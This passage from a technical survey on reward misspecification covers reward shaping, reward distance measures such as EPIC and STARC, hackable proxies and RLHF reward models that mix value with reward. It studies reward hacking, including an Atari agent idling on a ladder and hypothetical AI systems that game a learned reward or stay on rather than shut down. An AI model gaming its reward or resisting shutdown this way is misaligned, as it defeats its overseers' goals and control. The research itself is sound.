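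Lidayan and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car in a valley must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches the flag. They trained PPO with three kinds of extra reward for moving away from the bottom. A direct reward for distance from the bottom made the car climb higher early on, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the flag so it could keep collecting the reward. An ordinary potential based on the current distance kept the best policy intact but didn't help, possibly because the car lost the extra reward each time it rolled back. The third kind used a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back. With this potential, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner than with the task's own reward alone, and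 it didn't start avoiding the flag later.

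## How far off a reward can be before regret is high

Shaping theorems cover rewards that differ from the true one in specific ways that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A reward that a designer writes by hand or learns from data usually differs in some other way, and it is hard to judge whether the difference matters. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for entering s1 doesn't change the best policy, but a bonus of 0.2 replaces it with a bad one. To bound regret under the true reward in such cases, theorists need a distance between rewards that is small only when the regret is small.

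### Close in numbers, opposite in effect

The simplest distance treats a reward as a long list of numbers, one for every possible step, and takes the square root of the summed squared differences. *STARC* shows why this fails. For any reward R that isn't constant, εR and −εR get as close as we like as ε shrinks, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. With ε = 0.001 in the corridor, one reward gives 0.001 for reaching the goal and the other takes 0.001 away. They are 0.002 apart, but an optimal agent walks to the goal under one and avoids it forever under the other. Conversely, rewards of 1 and 1,000 for reaching the goal are 999 apart but rank policies in the same order.

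Many researchers evaluate a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that an agent can fail with a good reward because training went badly, or succeed with a bad one. Suppose a user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unreachable after deployment, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

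### Rewards that rank every policy alike

A useful distance should be zero between rewards that order all policies the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in a given finite environment, two rewards do this if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistribution over next states. As an example of redistribution, if an action leads to x or y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either has the same expected value as 2 for x and 0 for y, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition, such as a jump from s0 straight to the goal in the corridor.

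Three numbers, one for each cell, determine how any reward in the corridor ranks policies. Each number is how much the expected return from that cell rises if an agent that flips a coin at every step instead steps right once and then goes back to flipping. For the true reward, the gains are 0.043 at s0, 0.138 at s1 and 0.264 at s2. Stepping left loses the same amounts. The expected return of any policy is the coin flipper's return plus these gains and losses, weighted by the policy's occupancy measure. For the straight walk, this gives 0.429 + 0.043 + 0.9 × 0.138 + 0.81 × 0.264 = 0.81.

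Shaping with a potential that is zero at the goal leaves the three numbers unchanged, and doubling the reward doubles them. Two rewards therefore rank all policies alike when one reward's three numbers are a positive multiple of the other's. With the bonus of 0.5 for entering s1, the numbers are 0.149, −0.076 and −0.318. Treated as vectors, the numbers with and without the bonus are about 145 degrees apart.

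### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues built the first distance of this kind, which they call EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It removes shaping by replacing each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') − M(s) + γ(M(s') − M₀)

Here M(x) is the average reward for taking a random action in state x and landing in a random state, and M₀ is the average of M(x) over random states x. Shaping R with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from both R(s, a, s') and M(s), so those changes cancel. It also adds γΦ(s') to R(s, a, s') and subtracts it from γM(s'), so those changes cancel too, and the M₀ term removes the constant that remains. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It is a pseudometric, meaning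 that two different rewards can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this as ideal for recognising equivalent rewards with different numerical values.

EPIC detects differences that the rollout method misses. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which walks along the middle row. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policy for one of the rewards detours along the top to avoid a fall. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

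Their main theorem bounds the regret of using the best policy for R_B when the true reward is R_A:

J_A(π*_A) − J_A(π*_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K grows when the chosen distribution over steps gives little weight to those the two optimal policies take. The bound holds even in unseen environments, as long as the distribution covers the steps that occur there, but it is very loose. If we count the goal as a state and weight all steps in the corridor equally, K is 32 and the factor in front of ‖R_A‖ is 16 × 32 × 10 = 5,120. D must be below about 0.001 for the bound to fall below 0.81, the most an agent can lose in the corridor.

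The random draws are a problem when the reward is a neural network. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) observe that EPIC evaluates the network on steps between arbitrary pairs of states, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Training didn't include such steps, so the network's outputs for them are unreliable. Their distance, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment instead. It predicted policy performance better than EPIC on a navigation task with several agents and on a robot arm task. But it lacks EPIC's protection against changes in how the environment works, so Wulfe and colleagues recommend it for physical settings where such changes are unlikely.

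Neither EPIC nor DARD removes redistribution. Suppose that two rewards each give 1,000 for the impossible jump from s0 to the goal, but one gives 1 for entering the goal from s2 and the other takes 1 away. They rank policies in the corridor in opposite orders. EPIC still puts them only about 0.001 apart, because their rewards for the jump are equal and much larger than the rewards that differ. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would still work if such a jump became possible, and in that case the two rewards would lead to much the same behavior. In the corridor, where the jump is impossible, the distance is badly misleading. DARD's last term can also include impossible steps, and Skalse and colleagues note that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

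### STARC

To fix this, Skalse and colleagues defined a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. The formula is

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

The function c removes shaping and redistribution together, n measures the size of the result so that dividing by it removes scale, and m is an ordinary distance. (If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays zero.) One choice of c is

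c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

where S' is the next state that the environment actually produces and V^π is the value function of some fixed policy π. If π flips a coin, this yields the three numbers for the corridor, with a minus sign for steps left. For m, Skalse and Abate take half the numerical distance, so that d runs from 0 to 1.

What distinguishes STARC from its predecessors is a bound that works in both directions. If the proxy R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then moving from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

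J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

under the true reward R₁, for some constant U. There is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such move costs L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂) or more. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

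The upper bound follows from the fact that if two standardised rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same return under both, say within k. In the worst case, the proxy understates π₁ by k and overstates π₂ by k, so moving from π₁ to π₂ without changing the proxy return can lose at most 2k of true return. Undoing the standardisation turns this loss into a share of the range in return from the worst policy to the best. EPIC has no bound of this form because it measures loss against the size of the reward, which can be enormous even when the range is tiny, as with the reward of 1,000 for the impossible jump.

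For the corridor we can work out the distances exactly, using the coin-flipping policy and Skalse and Abate's choice of m. The last two columns give regret as a share of the range of true returns.

| Reward used in training | Plain distance from true reward | STARC distance | Worst-case regret | Regret of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal plus the potential 0, 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
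| Goal plus 0.1 for entering s1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 per step right, −1 per step left | 2.24 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Goal plus 0.2 for entering s1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal plus 0.5 for entering s1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The plain distance is almost unrelated to regret, whereas the STARC distance never falls as the worst-case regret rises. The proxy with a bonus of 0.1 has a surprisingly bad worst case, even though its best policy is correct. Suppose an agent at s0 steps right only 12% of the time, otherwise bumping into the wall, and then walks straight to the goal. Its return is 0.47 under the true reward and 0.53 under the proxy. Moving back and forth between s0 and s1 also earns 0.53 under the proxy but nothing under the true reward, so a learner could switch from the first policy to the second without any drop in its proxy return.

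This example also shows why leaving U unspecified is a problem. U depends on the environment, and in the corridor it must be at least 5, so a distance above 0.2 guarantees nothing there.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret in randomly generated MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. Another choice of n and m raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a bad choice lowered an EPIC variant's to 0.052. The researchers measured regret only for optimal policies, so the experiment tests a narrower claim than the theorem.

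STARC was also tested on a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where it had to be estimated from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the true reward scored about 0.90, though it should have scored 0. A reward with an extra target scored 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the exact opposite 1.71. The order is right, but the estimates are too noisy to use in a regret bound.

A learner also can't always make the distance small, because the candidate rewards it chooses from may not include the true one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learning method there is some true reward for which the regret is of order √(Cε) plus a term that shrinks with more data. Here ε is the error of the best available approximation, and C depends on the problem. Halving the √(Cε) term therefore takes an approximation with a quarter of the error.

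### Proxies that never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π' such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π'),

and unhackable if there are none. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward distinguishes them, but it never reverses a ranking.

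In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

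The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but far fewer pairs of rewards are unhackable when policies can involve chance. Over the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable pair either orders policies the same way or includes a reward that gives every policy the same return. This rules out a useful proxy that safely ignores some details of the true reward.

The proof is short if the agent may pick a policy at random at the start of a run and then keep to it. The two rewards in an unhackable pair must share a best policy and a worst policy, and we can mix these two in any proportion. Suppose another policy π is as good as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but only as good as one with a 40% chance under the proxy. The 50% mixture is then worse than π under the true reward and better under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable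 pair, every policy must therefore be as good as the same mixture under both rewards, which means both rewards order the policies identically. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The proof requires only a small region in which the action probabilities can vary freely, and both sets contain one.

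Skalse and colleagues conclude from this that if the true reward expresses everything people care about, a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes is a proxy for it, and the pair will be hackable. They advise against optimising learned rewards as though they were specifications, and suggest using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

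However, the definition is very strict, and they concede that it may be too strict. It counts a reversal however small the loss, and it counts policies that training would never find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. It is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward ranks a policy that would do so too low. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to trouble. They report that Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings, and that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

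*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and counts it as hacking if the proxy's best policy has a lower true return than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022. With coin flips as the reference in the corridor, the bonus of 0.1 is harmless under this definition, because its best policy earns 0.81 and the coin flips earn 0.43. The bonus of 0.5 leads to hacking. Its correlation with the true reward is about two thirds over the steps that the coin flipper takes, but its best policy earns nothing, because optimisation takes the agent away from the behaviour on which the two rewards were correlated.

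### Fewer policies, or less optimisation

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a proxy have to limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

If the set of policies is finite, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't give all policies the same value. To find one, we can gradually change the true reward towards a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair has to tie just before it reverses, and the reward at that point qualifies. In the corridor, the bonus of 0.1 is unhackable if we allow only the eight deterministic policies, which excludes the hesitant agent from the table. The straight walk comes first under both rewards, and the true reward ranks the other seven policies equally. It is hard to restrict a neural network to a finite set of policies,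 because it usually outputs a probability for each action and can vary it continuously.

Limiting optimisation can work because the true return often rises before it falls. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true and proxy returns both rose at first, then the true return collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. The same happens in the corridor with a bonus of 0.2. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, computes the value function of the current policy and then switches to the action that looks best in each state. Starting from a policy that chooses actions by coin flip, it behaves as follows.

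| Round | Policy | Return under the proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flip a coin at every step | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 1 | Walk straight to the goal | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Pace between s0 and s1 | 1.05 | 0 |

A designer who stops after the first round gets the policy with the highest possible true return. Continuing to the proxy's optimum gains the last 4% of proxy return but loses all of the true return.

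The proxy return doesn't show when the true return starts to fall, so it is hard to know when to stop training. The designer can measure the true return now and then, if that is possible. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that doesn't require these measurements. In the space of occupancy measures, the two rewards are directions. If the angle between them is at most θ, a policy change within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction can't lower the true return. Early in training, the learner can often move almost straight in that direction. Later, the limits on what any policy can do force it to turn away, and the rule halts training when it would turn by more than 90° − θ. The designer still needs a trustworthy upper bound on the angle between the rewards, and a cautious bound may halt training while the true return is still rising.

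### What behaviour leaves open

All these distances compare a proxy with a known true reward. The true reward is often unknown, and researchers try to infer it from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards may fit the data equally well even if the data are unlimited, in which case the reward is only partially identifiable.

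How precisely the reward can be identified depends on the data. An optimal agent in the corridor behaves the same whether it is rewarded for reaching the goal or for each step right. Someone who knew the agent's full ranking of policies could tell these two rewards apart, but could not distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, scale or redistribution. This assumes a correct model of how behaviour follows from reward. Skalse and Abate note that real people fit no simple model, and that learning the model and the reward together from the same data always admits degenerate solutions, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

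Ambiguity about the reward does no harm as long as the same behaviour is optimal under all the rewards that remain, which can depend on the environment. Scaling the reward by a positive constant never changes which behaviour is optimal. Shaping doesn't either, whatever the transition probabilities, provided the agent uses the discount factor the shaping was built with. For example, if the potential is 0 at the goal and −1 in every other cell, shaping with γ = 0.9 adds 0.1 to the reward for each step that doesn't reach the goal. Pushing against the wall forever then has a return of 1, and walking to the goal has a return of 1.81. But for an agent with γ = 0.99 that receives the same reward, pushing against the wall has a return of 10, and walking to the goal has a return of about 2.16.

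Redistribution is safe only while the transition probabilities stay the same. If the action that led to x or y with equal chance starts always leading to y, one reward function gives 1 for it and the other gives 0. A penalty of 10 on the impossible jump from s0 to the goal makes no difference until someone installs a door there, and then the agent avoids it. Rewards that share only an optimal policy are even less reliable, as in the example of the user who ranked A above B above C. Watching the same agent in several environments narrows down what its reward could be. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing this in 2021 for one common model of behaviour.

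STARC is still usable when the designer can foresee the change of environment. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing it with the transitions of the environment where the system will work. The bound then applies to any two policies in that environment, so it holds for a learner that stops halfway or settles on a mediocre policy. This is a considerable advance on theorems that compare only optimal policies.

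The theorem still applies only to moves from one policy to another that the proxy ranks as improvements, or at least as no loss, in that environment. Suppose the true reward is for reaching the flag, the designer trains with exactly that reward, and after deployment the flag hangs at either end with equal probability. The distance between the proxy and the true reward is zero by any measure. An agent that has learned to walk right then averages about 0.41, against 0.81 for one that follows the flag. The proxy ranks the flag-follower higher, just as the true reward does, so the theorem holds, but it does not help. The two agents tie in the training environment, so which one training produces depends on the learner and its data, and the bound includes neither.

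## When a reward learned from people mixes means and ends

Designers who can't write down the true reward often learn a proxy from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to train chatbots, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and an algorithm looks for a reward that explains the choices. The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, is that people add up the true reward in each segment and tend to pick the larger sum. If the first segment's sum exceeds the second's by d, the person picks the first with probability

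1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A tie is a coin flip, and a lead of 3 wins about 95% of the time.

The four-cell corridor shows the problem with this assumption. Suppose one segment is a step from s1 to s2 and the other is a step from s1 back to s0. Neither step earns any reward, so a person who added up rewards would choose at random. Real people would presumably pick the step towards the goal, and the algorithm can fit that choice only by giving the step some reward of its own. The resulting harm depends on how people judge segments and what kind of reward the algorithm fits.

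### Judging a segment by its mistakes

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by how far it departs from the best possible decisions. They measure this with the optimal advantage function,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. In the corridor, every step right has an advantage of 0, and a step left at s1, for example, has −0.171. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and people tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

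In one example, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first car because only the second has touched anything, but the regret model favours the second.

In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, the same group (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they add up rewards. They point out that both models of how people judge give each step a number, add up the numbers and put the difference between the sums into the same formula. The algorithm therefore fits the numbers people used, which are advantages, and treats them as rewards.

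This turns out to be almost harmless if the fit is exact. Writing out Q* gives

A*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − V*(s)],

which is the true reward shaped with the potential Φ = V*, averaged over next states. By the shaping theorem, the optimal policies therefore stay the same. The corridor's advantages are exactly the rewards that the perfect potential produced there.

Knox and colleagues also prove directly that an agent trained with advantages as its rewards follows the original optimal policy. The best action in every state earns 0 and no action earns more, so the highest possible return from any state is 0. An action's Q-value is then its immediate reward, which is its advantage, so the best action is the one with the highest advantage. This holds for any discount factor below 1, even if the designer picks the wrong one.

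The result can fail without discounting. If the corridor has γ = 1 and gives reward only at the goal, every step has an advantage of zero, because the agent can always collect the full reward later. An agent trained on these advantages has no reason to go to the goal. A penalty for each step, which most of the paper's grid worlds include, removes the problem.

Using advantages as the reward also makes learning easier, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In 100 random grid worlds, Q-learning improved faster with advantages learned from 100,000 simulated choices than with the true reward. But taking the action with the highest learned advantage worked even better and required no reinforcement learning.

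### Errors that reward an agent for not finishing

With limited data, the algorithm learns only an approximation of the advantage. Even with unlimited data, its scores can be off by a constant if all segments have the same length. Adding a constant to every step's score raises the totals of both segments in a comparison equally, so people's choices can't determine the constant. The constant doesn't affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action, but an agent that treats scores as rewards receives it at every step until the run ends.

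If we add c to every advantage in the corridor, the agent earns 2.71c by walking straight to the goal and 10c − 0.81 by pushing against the wall forever. Once c exceeds about 0.11, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. A negative constant can instead make an agent end a run that it should continue.

Knox and colleagues reduce this problem by treating the end of a run as a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. They include these idle steps in the segments, so that people also compare finishing early with carrying on. Otherwise, the experimenter has to discard segments in which the run ends early. In 30 random grid worlds, the idle steps brought the highest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. The paper reports a large effect on agents that used the scores as rewards. (A figure caption credits the improvement to agents that took the highest-scoring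 action, probably by mistake, since a constant can't change which action that is.)

Errors in the approximated advantage that vary between states can also keep an agent from finishing. The exact advantage never sums to more than zero around a loop, but the approximation can. An agent that doesn't discount future reward can then collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop forever. If the approximation sums to less than zero around every loop, the agent always ends the run, even in tasks where it should continue.

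An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), reports a test of this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. In all but 75 runs, agents that used scores as rewards performed the same as agents that took the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. But the researchers found the rule by analysing 90 such worlds, apparently the same ones. They also don't know what determines the sign, so a designer can't tell in advance which way a learned reward will err.

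Knox and colleagues use the regret model to reinterpret how developers trained ChatGPT and Llama 2. The developers fitted a score to people's comparisons of single responses, then trained the language model to produce high-scoring responses without considering later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes a response's effect on later turns. This explains why the method can work, provided people judge a response by where the conversation could go from there.

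### A reward for being in a promising position

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a different way of confusing reward with value. They imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case she would welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumed she liked vegetables would cook more of them.

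They represent the confusion as a mixture. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V*,

where r is the true reward and β lies above 0 and at most 1. They don't discount, and they judge a policy by its average reward per step. V* is therefore a relative value, the total by which future rewards exceed or fall short of the optimal average.

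Their example has three states and never ends. The common state gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on from it reaches the intermediate state with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1, and moving on from it leads to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M. The agent always returns from the terminal goal to the common state on the next step. It can also choose to stay in the common or intermediate state.

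Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so it earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. No policy does better. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives a reward of 1 in the intermediate state. Under the proxy, always moving on then earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The proxy's best policy therefore stays there forever, and its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in that state has the same effect.

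With the common state's value set to 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal has a value of 19.81. The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal because leaving the common state takes so long. The proxy that gives a reward of 1 in the intermediate state corresponds to a mixture with about 10% of V*, and slightly more than 6% is enough to trap the agent. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, about 0.2% is enough.

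The paper's first theorem generalises this calculation. If the degree of conflation never falls below some positive β*, then for large enough M and small enough ε the proxy's best policy has an average true reward of −1. In the extended version, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this for ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*². These conditions are stricter than necessary. When the degree of conflation is 10%, they require M to exceed 900, though the trap already works at M = 20.

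The second theorem shows how a learned reward can come to contain V*. It assumes that people judge a segment by the reward collected before its last state plus the value of that state. They compare pairs of single steps that begin in the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. The algorithm assigns a reward to each state and is fitted as if people added these rewards up. With unlimited data, it learns V* plus a constant. This happens because the shared starting state cancels out, so people's choices depend only on the difference in value between the two states reached, which the algorithm treats as a difference in reward.

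The third theorem combines this learning method with the three-state example. The learned reward is then V* itself rather than a slight mixture of reward and value, and the best policy for it has a true average of −1 whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/100, M must exceed only about 1.01. Marklund and colleagues add that longer segments produce some mixture of the two and that severe misalignment still follows, but they don't prove this.

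### When the problem is severe

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the environment that make conflating means and ends dangerous. Some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average. An agent rewarded for value can then collect more of that reward by staying just short of the goal than by reaching it.

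A likely case of a learned reward mixing means and ends comes from 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward. This fits the theory well, though the evidence that the reward rose during the climb is a video of a single game.

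Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts that it is good to get a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. Since a cured patient leaves, the system could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by building up to longer ones. If people want a system to shut down, a reward function learned from them might reward each step towards shutdown. The system could then collect more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. This differs from the usual argument that a system resists shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

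Marklund and colleagues prove the first theorem only for the three-state example. They say their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They leave a general theorem and experiments in realistic environments to future work.

### Differences in value and payments for value

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about rewards that contain V*. The table shows why, using the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The last column is the true reward plus the average change in V* over the step.

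| State and choice | True reward | V* as the reward | True reward plus change in V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, move on | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state, move on | −1 | 18.63 | 0.19 |
| Intermediate state, stay | −1 | 18.63 | −1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 0.19 |

With V* as the reward, the agent receives 18.63 for every step it spends in the intermediate state. With the change in V*, it gains 18.63 when it arrives there from the common state, gains nothing by staying, and loses all it has gained when it returns to the common state. The changes cancel over a cycle, so every policy has the same average as under the true reward. Subtracting the optimal average, 0.19, from the last column gives the advantages.

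Different views of human judgement explain only part of the difference in results. When a person at s1 in the corridor compares a step right with a step left, the step right has 0.171 less regret. If the person instead judges by the discounted value of the next cell, the step right leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.81, which is also 0.171. In a deterministic environment, the two models predict identical choices whenever both segments start in the same state.

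The reward the algorithm learns from those choices depends on the form of reward it fits. If it assigns a reward to each action in each cell, it can explain the choices by using the advantages as rewards. If it can only assign a reward to each cell the agent enters, it has to make s2 worth 0.171 more than s0. Repeating this for the other comparisons gives rewards of 0, 0.081, 0.171 and 0.271 for s0, s1, s2 and the goal. Moving back and forth between s1 and s2 then earns a discounted total of 1.24, while walking to the goal earns 0.45.

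The choices again determine the rewards only up to an added constant. If we lower all four rewards by 0.271, so that entering the goal gives 0 and entering any other cell gives a negative reward, the agent walks straight to the goal. Adding a constant can't fix the three-state example, because its runs never end and the constant changes every policy's average by the same amount.

### How people choose, and what they believe

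The regret and value models can predict different preferences when segments start in different states. A step right from s0 and one from s2 both have zero regret, but a person who judges by value prefers the second because it reaches the goal. The models can also differ when luck affects the outcome. In the three-state example, two agents may both try to leave the common state and only one succeed. Their regret is the same because their decisions were equally good, but the value model scores the lucky one 18.63 higher.

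Knox and colleagues have better evidence about real people. In 2022 they collected choices from people who watched segments of a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted these choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it produced policies that served people's goals better. But the task was deterministic, so the study couldn't show whether people ignore luck. The model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less true where people have less expertise, and in 2024 they wrote that the model doesn't describe human preferences in every case.

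The value model has less direct support. Marklund and colleagues call it plausible, citing Christiano and colleagues' observation that learned rewards tend to express anticipated rewards. This observation is evidence against summed reward, but regret could produce the same pattern. They also cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, in which people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one, as the regret model suggests. But Ho and colleagues also found that an agent that treats such feedback as reward can end up staying in unrewarding states, so feedback isn't guaranteed to be a safe reward just because people judge actions instead of states.

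Both results also assume that people know the true V*. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* what can happen when people are wrong about it. In their example, a robot at the left edge of a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. A person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that stepping off the left edge would bring the robot out on the right. The person's advantages therefore favour moving left, and an agent that uses them as rewards pushes against the left wall. The shaping theorem doesn't prevent this, because the advantages are based on values for a grid that wraps around, which the real one doesn't.

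The same thing can happen if the person is right but the environment later changes. Suppose the controls at s1 are reversed, so choosing "right" takes the agent to s0. Under the learned advantages, "right" still earns 0 there and "left" still earns −0.171, so the agent keeps choosing "right" and never reaches the goal. If the reward instead depended on the cell the agent reached, through γV*(s') − V*(s), the agent would lose 0.171 by going back and would switch to "left". The learned advantages can't adapt this way because they already average over the old transitions.

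Marklund and Van Roy propose to learn the reward and the person's value estimates separately. Their algorithm scores a segment by its *bootstrapped return*,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

and fits both r and V to the choices. The designer then trains the agent on r and discards V. They prove that r ranks possible futures correctly even if the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong. The proof assumes that some reward expresses the person's goals and that the person judges each segment by imagining how it would continue. The imagined continuation must also be one in which the starting point makes no lasting difference.

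They tested this with two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed they could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Larger value estimates slowed learning. Showing only pairs of segments that end in the same state sped it up, because V then cancels out.

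The method also works if people add up rewards, since V can be zero. If people judge by regret and hold false beliefs, the method fails like the others, because their mistakes enter the score of every step instead of only the last term. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult. In an environment like their three-state example, a small remainder of V* in the learned reward is enough to trap the agent. Van Roy therefore recommends that a system keep learning about the reward while it acts, especially when uncertainty about the reward creates a large risk.

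## The argument that the optimal policy is the wrong thing to study

An agent that waits forever just short of the goal is following the optimal policy for a badly learned reward. Whether training would ever produce such an agent is a separate question. Under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that alignment researchers mostly get this question wrong.

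Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather press the button that delivers its reward than put rubbish away unrewarded. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer need not have any internal representation of reward.

He has narrowed the argument over time. In November 2022 he withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, and in September 2023 he restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. These adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. The argument has four premises:

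1. Convergence theorems guarantee that a learner reaches the optimal policy only if it explores more thoroughly than any real agent does.
2. In policy-gradient training, reward only determines how each update changes the network.
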